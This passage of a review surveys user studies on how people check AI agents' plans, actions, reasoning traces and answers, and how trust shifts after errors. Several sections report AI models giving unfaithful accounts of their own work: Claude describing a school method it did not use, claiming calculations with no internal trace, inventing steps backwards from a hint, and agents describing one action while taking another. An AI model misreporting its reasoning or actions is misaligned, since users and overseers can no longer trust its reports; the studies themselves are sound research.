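The averages did not differ significantly. Letting people edit the plan significantly improved results for the currency exchange and significantly worsened them for the alarms, where the original plan was already right. Editing also lowered the average ratings of all three correct plans. Those plans started with top marks, so their ratings could not rise, but the worse alarm results show that editing did some harm.

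Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. The tutorial and bonus probably encouraged this. One participant still "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)" and would have preferred to test a plan before revising it. By comparison, only two of the 24 spreadsheet users in Kumar and colleagues' study edited a plan directly.

The experiment didn't allow this, but a newer planner described in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does. It shows the steps as a diagram, and users can run one step, inspect its output and ask the model to revise only the part they select. The 13 people who tried it worked at a research lab and used language models at least daily, so they were not typical end users.

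Approving actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could review its choice got the right result 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for the others. He, Demartini and Gadiraju conclude that involving people in execution is more consistently useful than involving them in planning. The evidence is weak, because approving actions significantly improved results on only this one task, and more than three-quarters of the people who could review the choice still ended up with the wrong trip.

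People still need to check an agent's actions even when its plan is good. Participants had a top-rated plan in 717 cases, but 235 of those still ended in a wrong result. In about half of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. In most of the others, it failed to produce a valid action.

Reading a description of each action may not be enough to catch mistakes. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) examines agents that carry out long tasks. In an early study for the paper, the most common error was that the agent described one action but took another. Participants also sometimes missed where a problem had started, because the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself.

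Checking plans and actions took effort. People who could edit plans found the work more mentally demanding, more rushed and more frustrating, and they were less confident in the plans.

### Trust in good and bad plans

Trust in the plans was calibrated about 50% of the time in every group. Someone who trusted all six plans would also have scored 50%, since three were correct, so this result doesn't show that people judged half the plans well.

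The published figures suggest that many people did something close to this. Among those who had to use the original plans, an average of about 87% trusted them, whether the plans were faulty or correct.

A plan's rating is an imperfect standard for judging people's trust, because they were asked about the outcome. In the fully automatic group, 78% of attempts with the faulty credit card plan counted as correct, but only 6% of attempts with the correct Japan plan did. People's judgement looks no better when their trust is compared with actual results. Between 79% and 94% of this group trusted each plan, while success rates ranged from 0% to 98%.

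He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they were clear, well organised and mostly complete. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare these plans with untidy ones.

### Hidden rules in a meeting scheduler

A person who realises something is wrong may still be unable to fix it if the tool hides the relevant step. Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of problem in *I Want It That Way*, using MeetMate, a chatbot for scheduling meetings. A language model turns each of the user's preferences into a short piece of Python code that tests whether a time is acceptable. Ordinary optimisation software then searches for times that fit. The user sees the suggested time and a brief explanation, but not the code.

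Ten employees of a technology company used MeetMate, which ran on GPT-3, to schedule meetings at a fictional start-up. The researchers recorded 14 errors they call hallucinations, although most were misinterpretations of a request rather than invented content.

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 6 | "After 11am" becomes before 11am |
| Different meaning of a term | 2 | "Afternoon" includes a meeting that ends at noon |
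| Wrong judgement about what the system can handle | 3 | It rejects a 2–3pm slot because the user mentions sunny weather |
| Wrong action | 1 | A request to move a meeting changes an attendee's priority |
| Only part of the request carried out | 2 | It makes attendees optional but ignores the date |

In the first example, the search software could work correctly and still suggest the wrong times because it was following a reversed rule. The same kind of reversal affected a request for a meeting within 24 hours. The participant guessed that MeetMate wasn't counting from the present, which was wrong but reasonable given what they could see.

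Lawless and colleagues found that in all 14 cases, participants knew too little about the system to work out what had gone wrong. They often couldn't tell whether MeetMate had misunderstood them or was unable to do what they asked. One participant's first reaction was to blame the wording and ask again. Another complained about having to write the same preference in four different ways.

The study had no version with visible rules, so it can't show whether seeing them would have helped. Python code would mean little to most end users. A plain sentence such as "The meeting must start before 11am" would be easier to correct, but only if people read it. Several participants missed the short explanations MeetMate already gave.

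### Rules that users approve and software checks

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that uses GPT-4 to extract rules from a user's request and present them in plain English. The user ticks the correct rules or asks for new versions, then sets a slider to show how strict each one is. Meanwhile, GPT-4 writes a plan. A model checker, a program that systematically tests whether something obeys formal rules, compares the plan with the rules and lists any that it breaks. GPT-4 uses this list to revise the plan, making up to three attempts before the user has to adjust something.

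The model checker needs the rules in a formal notation. Suppose someone planning a dinner wants to mix the ingredients for meatballs before browning them. In simplified form, the rule is:

(not browning) U (mixing)

The U means "until", so no browning may happen until the ingredients are mixed. But the example in the VeriPlan paper puts a G in front of the whole rule, which means the rule must hold at every moment. Taken literally, it then applies again after the mixing and forbids browning until someone mixes the ingredients a second time, so a good recipe that mixes them only once would fail the check.

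GPT-4 translates the rules into formal notation and back into English, and translates the plan for the checker. The check itself is exact, but any of these translations could be wrong, and a user who approved the English version of the rules would have no way of knowing. Liu and colleagues' Excel add-in is safer in this respect because it translates with fixed rules.

Failed attempts can also mislead the user. In the paper's main example, a family counsellor has to take three relatives to another room, one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. After several failures, the user relaxes the one-at-a-time rule, which is a hospital safety requirement. The user didn't need to do this, because the counsellor can first take the person who conflicts with both of the others, bring that person back after taking the second relative, then take the third and return for the first. The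 checker had shown only that particular plans broke the rules, not that every possible plan would.

Twelve people recruited through university mailing lists tested VeriPlan. Each worked on two of three scenarios: moving the relatives, cooking several dishes or planning a busy week. In each scenario, they tried the full system and three reduced versions, and rated them on seven-point scales. The table compares the reduced versions with the full system.

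| Version | Perceived performance | Usefulness | Ease of use | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sliders | No significant difference | Lower | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| No way to review and correct rules | Lower | Lower | No significant difference | Lower |
| GPT-4 alone | Lower | Lower | No significant difference | Lower |

Reviewing the rules seems to have mattered more to participants than the sliders did. Without the review, five people gave up after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong and they couldn't correct them. One said there was no point in continuing, since they would have to check every plan by hand. The sliders were harder to understand, and four people were unsure what a given percentage would do.

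These ratings measure how well the system seemed to work. Lee and colleagues did not report how many of the final plans were correct, so the study can't show that VeriPlan produced better plans or that people caught more errors.

Participants' comments suggest why an automatic check might be useful. When they used GPT-4 alone, eight of the 12 had trouble monitoring errors and checking answers by hand. One admitted that if they had paid less attention, "I would have been possibly just accepted its answer", assuming the machine was intelligent. This describes overreliance well, though it is only one person's account of what might have happened.

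Participants also called the model checker a "safety net". But like FlowCheck, it can't test a rule the user forgot to mention, and a low slider setting makes it less likely to test a rule at all. The study didn't examine whether people became less careful after a plan passed.

### Reading, editing and automatic checking

The currency exchange shows why it matters whether people can edit a plan or only read it. Someone reading the plan would notice the missing sale only if they remembered that each main step allowed one action. Editing let that person fix the problem, but it also let others spoil the alarm plan.

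A program could catch the missing sale by checking for two exchanges, without relying on anyone's memory. It would have to check the actions rather than the written plan, which already listed both exchanges. It would work best alongside a readable list of rules, so the user could notice a wrong or missing rule.

### Newer models and prompts to think

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, so the success rates in the 2025 experiment are a poor guide to current agents. The findings about trust may last longer, because they concern how people read a tidy plan. If most plans are now correct, people who trust them all will be right more often, but they will also get less practice at finding the wrong ones.

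*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used a somewhat newer model, GPT-4o. Participants reviewed plans for writing tasks and couldn't edit them, so the study isn't a replication. Each of the 214 participants saw five plans with the resulting drafts. Three of the plans each contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which the draft repeated.

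Before giving their final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group did neither. Overreliance was lowest in the group that considered assumptions and highest in the group that considered a failed or changed step. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group.

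After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that considering assumptions was associated with less accurate judgements than answering no question, although the raw results showed the opposite. The same analysis also reversed the finding that people judged faulty plans less accurately than correct ones. The researchers may have coded accuracy the wrong way round, but until someone resolves the conflict, the study is weak evidence that either question helps.

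Participants thought the question about a failed or changed step was more helpful, even though the people who answered it accepted faulty work most often.

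## Checking the model's written reasoning

A plan lists what an agent will do. Many models also write out how they reach an answer, either as a short worked solution or as a long record of attempts and checks. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. It usually arrives with the answer, so users can't edit it first to prevent a mistake, but they may be able to find the step where the answer went wrong.

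Two experiments tested whether a clearer layout helps people check a model's reasoning, with different results. Both used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. One problem asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor with ten 6-inch tiles along its width and twenty along its length. The width is 60 inches (5 feet) and the length is 120 inches (10 feet), so the area is 50 square feet. A solution that converted 60 inches to 6 feet would give 60 square feet even if every later step were sound, but a reader who checked the conversion would find the mistake.

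### Self-contained steps

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model, Llama 3.3-70B, divide its solutions into steps that people could check one at a time. Each step listed its goal, the facts or earlier results it relied on, and its own result. Clicking on part of a step highlighted everything that part depended on. A user who found a mistake could write a correction at that step, and the model then kept the earlier steps and rewrote the later ones.

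The model solved 95.9% of the maths test problems in this format, compared with 95.3% when it wrote ordinary reasoning. But the format made its responses about three times as long, partly because of hidden tags and partly because each step repeated information from earlier ones.

In the user study, 80 people each judged four solutions, two right and two wrong. The wrong ones contained mistakes that Llama had made by itself.

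| | Self-contained steps (37 people) | Ordinary text (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised a mistake | 13 | 24 |
| Successful corrections among those people | 36% | 60% |

People found the self-contained steps significantly easier to use and more useful. However, Schröppel tested only for a difference in the expected direction. Two-sided tests on the published statistics give p values of about 0.04 for ease of use and 0.09 for usefulness, so the evidence for greater usefulness is weak.

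Neither the difference in judgement nor the difference in correction was significant. The correction figures are especially uncertain because they leave out everyone who accepted both wrong solutions. This excluded 24 of the 37 people with self-contained steps and 19 of the 43 with ordinary text, a difference that could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08, Fisher's exact test).

The published figures also imply that the detection rate, here the share of wrong solutions that people flagged, was between about 24% and 35% with self-contained steps and between about 36% and 56% with ordinary text. People in both groups rated their trust above 6 out of 7, although half of the solutions they first saw were wrong.

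Schröppel excluded 42 of the 122 recruits because they failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text. The exclusions probably removed some careless participants and some who used outside tools, but they could also have left two groups that differed in ability.

### Interactive text, code and graphs

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary reasoning text with three interactive formats. One split the text into steps, another turned it into simplified computer code, and the third drew it as a graph, with arrows linking each quantity to the results that depended on it. All three showed the problem and a short summary beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour and had buttons for moving through the steps.

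The researchers analysed results from 125 university students, each of whom used one format to judge ten solutions. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, such as a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. Students who thought a solution was wrong also had to say which step contained the error.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
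| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Students using each of the three interactive formats judged significantly more solutions correctly and identified significantly more faulty steps than students reading ordinary text. No two formats differed significantly in the time students took. The graph had the best results on all three measures, but the interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in how accurately students judged solutions.

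The paper reports the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, for time and for finding the faulty step. Three measures would almost never produce identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The separate comparisons between formats still support the gains in accuracy and in finding the faulty step.

A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format. An interactive format could therefore have raised scores just by making students more suspicious. The results for finding the faulty step suggest this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Solutions had four to seven steps, so a random guess would usually be wrong. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about how often students mistake correct solutions for wrong ones.

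### Why the results differ

Length is one plausible reason. Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same reasoning, while Schröppel's format added a lot of text. When each step repeats the relevant facts, readers don't have to remember them, but they have more to read. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of the structure. Neither experiment tested this by varying length alone.

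The playback controls may have helped, but the evidence is weak. Unlike interactive text and the graph, the code format didn't show one step at a time, yet students who used it did about as well as those with interactive text. The colours, the summary or the view of the problem beside the solution could equally explain the improvement. Schröppel's interface also had separate steps and clickable links, so interactivity in general can't explain the difference.

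The errors themselves probably mattered more. Even with ordinary text, Zhou and colleagues' students identified the faulty step in about two-thirds of the wrong solutions, while Schröppel's participants flagged at most 56% of wrong solutions. A planted error typically changes one step in an otherwise sound solution, whereas a model's own mistake can be a misreading of the question that carries through every later step. Self-contained steps may do little to help people catch this kind of mistake, because each step can look right by itself.

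Schröppel's comparison is also less controlled. The model wrote the two groups' solutions from different prompts, so the mistakes may have differed as well as the layout. Each person saw only two wrong solutions, so one unusually subtle mistake could have had a large effect on the results. Zhou and colleagues drew on 450 faulty solutions and could show each one in any format.

Each person in Schröppel's study judged only four solutions, so the results are less precise than those based on ten. Low statistical power still doesn't explain the disagreement very well. The published standard errors give a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of self-contained steps on accuracy, from 17 percentage points worse to 5 points better. The study could have missed a small benefit, but its results don't fit well with the gains of 7 to 12 points that Zhou and colleagues found.

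The share of wrong solutions may be another reason. People who keep finding mistakes have good reason to use a clear layout to look for more, while people who see a mixture of right and wrong solutions may take the clear layout as a sign of quality.

An experiment in *HoT* (2025) supports the second possibility. Sixty-three students judged answers to maths and reading questions, and half of the answers were wrong. Some students saw plain answers, while others saw answers with coloured highlights that linked each fact to its mention in the question.

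| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Average time | 47 s | 62 s |

The highlights made people faster and more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. *HoT* argues that the highlights should still improve accuracy in practice because models are usually right. On these figures, they would improve accuracy if the model were right more than about 75% of the time. But accuracy gives equal weight to a needless check and a missed error, and in most work the missed error does more harm.

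Zhou and colleagues used similar colours and got the opposite effect on wrong solutions. Their formats had other features, so this doesn't prove that the share of wrong solutions caused the difference. Testing that would require showing the same formats to groups that see errors in, say, 10%, 50% or 90% of the solutions.

### Ratings and accuracy

In Schröppel's study, people preferred the self-contained steps but did not judge the solutions more accurately with them. In earlier studies, people also liked the helper columns in spreadsheets and the editable plans, but did not get measurably better results with them.

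In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they added information to an interface one layer at a time. Twelve people answered questions about fictional company documents. They could open the documents and were given AI answers to help them, many of which contained planted errors. GPT-5 checked each sentence of the AI answers against the documents, and the interface showed the results in three ways.

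| What people saw | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradictions and unsupported claims | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and written explanations | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting significantly improved accuracy compared with the plain answer. Adding explanations to the two colours brought no further measurable gain, though Kamei and colleagues note that the experiment could have missed a modest one. People tended to rank the interfaces with more information as more useful.

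These highlights pointed to likely errors, while those in *HoT* pointed to supporting facts. That may be why they helped people get more answers right instead of making them accept more wrong ones. They were also reliable: GPT-5 classified about 97% of the sentences correctly. When the researchers deliberately swapped the labels in an exploratory follow-up, accuracy was lower.

Ratings and accuracy sometimes agree. Zhou and colleagues' students rated the graph highest for helping them understand the solution and find mistakes, and it also had the highest accuracy. But the format they most wanted to use for studying maths was interactive text, which had the lowest accuracy of the three interactive formats. Ratings are useful for showing whether people would be willing to use a checking tool, but they can't replace a count of the errors people catch.

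A reader can understand a trace without finding its mistakes. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presented the long traces of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in two ways, as a timeline and as a set of expandable boxes. The study's 18 participants understood the model's strategy better with either display than with the raw text, and felt that it took less effort. Much of the raw text was repetitive. In the trace for one simple maths problem, about 65% of the steps checked or refined a solution that the model had already found. A summary that skips such steps makes the strategy easier to see, but it can also leave out the line that contains the mistake.

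### Does the trace show how the model reached its answer?

The steps in a model's written reasoning can be correct without being the ones the model used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes research on the internal workings of its Claude models. To add 36 and 59, Claude used two processes in parallel, one that estimated the total and another that worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, Claude described the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

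That explanation is a false account of what happened inside the model, but it's still a good way to check the answer. Anyone can add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and confirm that the total is 95. Similarly, the steps of a proof can establish a result even if the mathematician first guessed it.

Other explanations don't offer a reliable check. When researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no sign of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and invented steps to reach that answer. A reader who can't do the calculation might find these steps just as convincing as real ones.

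Researchers can test how much a model relies on its written steps by changing one and seeing whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this with correct solutions from a fairly small model, Gemma-2-9B. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model reached a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time on GSM8K problems, usually without mentioning the error, but 40.9% of the time on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

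The written steps therefore had little influence on the answers to the easy problems. This is a problem when using GSM8K to study whether traces reveal how a model works, because the model may be able to answer without the trace. It matters less for the two layout experiments, which tested whether people could find a mistake on the page.

It's also hard to tell from the text which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model continue its reasoning many times from each step to measure how the step changed its chance of reaching its final answer. In one geometry solution, a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup made no difference, but a similar sentence about the position of one point raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. When asked to pick out the important steps, other language models did better than a simple baseline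 but missed much of what the measurements showed.

People did poorly on a related test. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences in a model's reasoning a later sentence depended on. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In one example, the right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model wrote something different a few lines later.

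This test is demanding because removing a filler sentence may change the order of a model's statements without changing its calculation or answer. The result shows that readers can't reconstruct how one sentence led to another, but they may still be able to tell whether a sentence is true.

Explanations can still contain real information about a model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other language models predicted Qwen 3 32B's behaviour correctly 71% of the time without its explanations and 81% with them. An explanation can therefore be incomplete or partly wrong and still help someone anticipate what a model will do.

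The gap between what a model writes and what it computes may be growing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could.

A model's explanation may be wrong about what influenced its output, and this matters more when users are fixing a mistake than when they are checking for one. They can check the floor area just by knowing whether 60 inches is 5 feet. But to work out why a tool gave a "professional" dashboard a dark theme, they need to know what actually influenced the design.

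### From arithmetic to creative work

Some parts of creative work are like the math word problems in GSM8K. A video editor may need six clips to add up to exactly 60 seconds, and someone furnishing a room may need to know whether a table leaves enough space to open a door. The user can check each step against known measurements, and an uncluttered layout with the relevant numbers beside the solution could plausibly help.

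The results apply less well to choices of style or meaning. A model can give sensible reasons for putting a sofa by the window or ending a story with a reunion, and no calculation will show that they are wrong. Breaking the reasons into steps may make the choice easier to discuss, but it could also make an arbitrary choice look carefully considered.

Zhou and colleagues also tested university students on problems meant for schoolchildren, so most participants could probably have solved them without help. Many creative users lack that advantage. A vibe coder who can't read code, for example, may not be able to judge a step in an explanation of that code, however clearly the tool presents it. Zhou and colleagues argue that their designs should also help people check spreadsheets and medical diagnoses, but they didn't test this.

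Everyone in these experiments also knew that their task was to judge whether each answer was right, but someone making a holiday video wants to finish it and may never open the trace. Even if they read the trace, sound reasoning about which chair to delete doesn't show that the tool deleted it.

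## How trust changes after people meet errors

People who judge a model's reasoning in an experiment usually expect some errors, but in everyday use, people's trust depends partly on which errors they notice. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experiences with ChatGPT. Five never used language models, which left 187.

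Of these, 82% had heard of hallucinations. Sixty-eight percent said they had met one, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. Among those who had met one, 58% said they recognized it by its poor content, such as an answer that contradicted itself or was plainly wrong.

Trust had stayed the same for 49% of users, fallen slightly for 20% and fallen a lot for 31%. Ryser and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to the situation instead of losing it altogether. Hardly anyone gave up the tools, but this conclusion understates the losses, since about half the users trusted the models less, most of them much less. The percentages seem to cover all 187 users, so the 49% probably includes people who had never knowingly met a hallucination. A few people probably lost trust because of the survey itself. After reading its example of a hallucination, one wrote, "Damn, now I have even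 less trust."

The written comments are better evidence that trust varies with the task. Ryser and colleagues identify influences on trust including people's expectations of the tool, their experience with it, their knowledge of the subject, their intuition and the stakes. One person wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but trusted it only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. This is a sensible way to decide when to check, but it isn't trust calibration, because a model is no more accurate when its mistakes matter less.

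Of the respondents, 38% said they always verify the model's answers, 51% verify them selectively and 11% never do. Several check when an answer feels wrong. Ryser and colleagues recommend using intuition this way but warn that it can mislead. People relying on it can only catch errors that seem odd, so they would miss a plausible false date.

Surveys can count only the errors that people noticed. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which classifies chat conversations, has a category for failures that the user doesn't catch, including cases where the user thanks the AI for a wrong answer. Someone who reports never having seen a hallucination may not have encountered any, or may have missed every one.

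A larger American survey shows how trust can grow without evidence. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check results at least sometimes. One person checked at first but had "become more trusting of its responses" with long use. This was reasonable if the early checks found few errors, but someone who has stopped checking won't find out if the tool gets worse or does less well on a new kind of task.

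### Wrong theories lead to wrong checks

People's beliefs about why models make things up also affect what they check. For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students what hallucinations they had seen, how they spot them and what they think causes them.

Of 96 comments students made about spotting hallucinations, slightly more than half described judging the answer itself, for example as illogical, too general or lacking sources. The rest described verifying the answer. About 70% of these comments mentioned an outside check, such as reading lecture notes or running the code. The other 30% mentioned going back to the same model to repeat the question, request a source or ask how confident it was.

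Wrong or invented citations were the most common problem, raised in nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about what had gone wrong. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that this is because people can easily check whether a paper exists, while seeing a flaw in an argument takes expertise.

Many students correctly explained that a model predicts likely words. Others thought it looks up answers in a database, like a search engine, and invents something when it finds nothing. That view wrongly implies that answers on well-documented topics are safe and that asking for a source reveals where the answer came from. Models make mistakes about well-documented topics too, and they can invent a source as easily as an answer. One student who asked for sources received "fake ones that don't exist".

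Believing that a chatbot looks up its answers can also lead people not to check them at all. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents trusted AI "because it has access to the entire internet", and one of Ryser and colleagues' assumed that ChatGPT got its information from valid Google sources. This belief is now partly true, since many chatbots search the web. But the model still writes the answer and can misreport what it found, as Xu and colleagues' storytelling assistant did when it attributed quotes to the wrong documents.

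Asking the model again can help, because a changed answer is a good reason for doubt. A repeated answer is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, since a model can make the same mistake twice. The link between wrong theories and wrong checks is plausible, but Shoufan and Esmaeil didn't measure it. They didn't match each student's theory to that student's checks or test how many hallucinations the students could catch.

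### What data-story authors delegate

People who publish their work have a stronger reason to check it. *Harnessing LLMs Without Surrendering Control* (2026) reports interviews with 12 experienced creators of data stories, which combine charts with a narrative. They readily let models code, debug and process data, but kept control of the theme, the order of the story and the look of the charts. Two settled the design before having the model write the code.

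The writers treated factual claims from a model as hypotheses to check, because they were answerable to their readers for the finished story. One first checked whether the link to the source was real, then whether the source supported the conclusion. The second check matters because a conclusion can go beyond the data even when every number is right. For example, a model might write that spending more on a film makes it earn more, when the chart it is describing shows only that budgets and earnings rise together.

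This caution meant that authors spent less time producing material and more time checking and correcting it. One said that reviewing the model's output instead of revising their own took away "part of the joy". Another found some of the model's writing convincing at first, but on a second reading saw that it wasn't really logical.

These authors are not typical end users. All had published research on data stories or won recognition in a contest for them, so they knew enough to dispute a claim. By contrast, the novices who made charts with ChatGPT in Lee and colleagues' study rarely tried to verify the underlying data. The interviews also rely on the authors' own accounts of what they do and don't measure how many false claims they catch.

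### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and people ended up agreeing with nine of those wrong answers. Their confidence in those nine cases averaged 6.15 out of 7, about the same as when they agreed with a right answer (5.97).

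Participants then tried the questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected a wrong one in the other three. But their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in only eight. One reason they gave for the rise was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer, so asking again may increase people's confidence more often than it corrects their mistakes.

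In the main experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. They saw responses from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Each response came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Nobody learned whether an answer was right. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the assistant.

| Response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
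|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. This is probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer often sounded likelier. Comparing the figures within each column is more useful. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them less likely to accept wrong answers and, if anything, more likely to accept right ones.

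Whether sources or explanations help more depends on how often the assistant is right. In the experiment, people with only sources answered about 53% of the questions correctly, compared with about 48% for those with only explanations. If people behaved the same way with a better assistant, explanations would lead to more correct answers than sources once the assistant was right more than about 75% of the time, though people would still accept most of its errors.

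Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The links were also real and relevant, which a chatbot's links may not be.

Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions appeared in the explanations for only three questions, so something else about those questions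 may account for part of the difference.

### What the model knows about its own errors

A model's internal calculations give some indication of which answers are likely to be wrong, but little of this information reaches the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each person estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to each answer, which participants couldn't see.

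The models' internal confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than the judgments of people who had read the models' ordinary explanations. When one right and one wrong answer were compared at random, the models' scores were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

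Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People thought an answer was less likely to be right when its explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues found this by selecting responses whose wording happened to match, rather than by testing matched wording on a new group.

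The matched wording did not help people answer more questions correctly. When it warned them that an answer was doubtful, they had only their own knowledge to find the right one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A writer who can look things up could make better use of a warning. In a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, adding "I'm not sure" raised the share of answers whose source people opened from 30% to 70%, but only six people took part.

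However it is worded, stated uncertainty is also limited by how well a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model may correctly estimate that about a quarter of its answers are wrong without identifying which ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, which means discarding more than half of its correct ones. Out of 100 answers, the user would see at most about 37 right ones and two wrong ones, instead of 75 and 25. Few people would want a writing assistant that withheld so many answers, and one that marked them all as doubtful instead would make its user check many correct answers needlessly.

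### Learning that an answer was wrong

The participants in these question-answering experiments never found out which answers were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning this changes how much people rely on an assistant.

In one experiment, 420 psychology students answered reasoning questions and then received advice from an AI assistant on five of them. For each student, the assistant was either right about all of the first four or wrong about all of them. On the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average). Half the students learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many of those who chatted with the assistant adopted its wrong answer to the fifth question.

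| First four answers | Students told the correct answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers relied far less on an assistant that had misled them. Among students who weren't told the answers, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. Feedback also made students easier to talk out of a correct belief when it showed that the assistant had got four answers right (top row).

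Students may partly notice an assistant's errors and still follow its advice. In another experiment without feedback, students rated the assistant that had been wrong four times as less accurate than the one that had been right four times. But when the inaccurate assistant disagreed with them on a final question they were unsure about, 89% adopted its answer, compared with 90% for the accurate assistant.

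These percentages are probably higher than they would be with an ordinary tool, because the researchers had instructed the model, GPT-4.5, to argue for its assigned answer as persuasively as it could. The effect of feedback is more likely to carry over to ordinary tools. If a chair stays in the room after a "deletion", the user can see at once that the tool failed, but they may never notice a false date in a travel email. Someone could therefore become wary of a tool's furniture placement and still trust its facts, even if it gets both wrong equally often. This may partly explain why Chen and Kristensson's participants trusted the system least in the city, where many of the errors were easy to see.

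### When errors become rare

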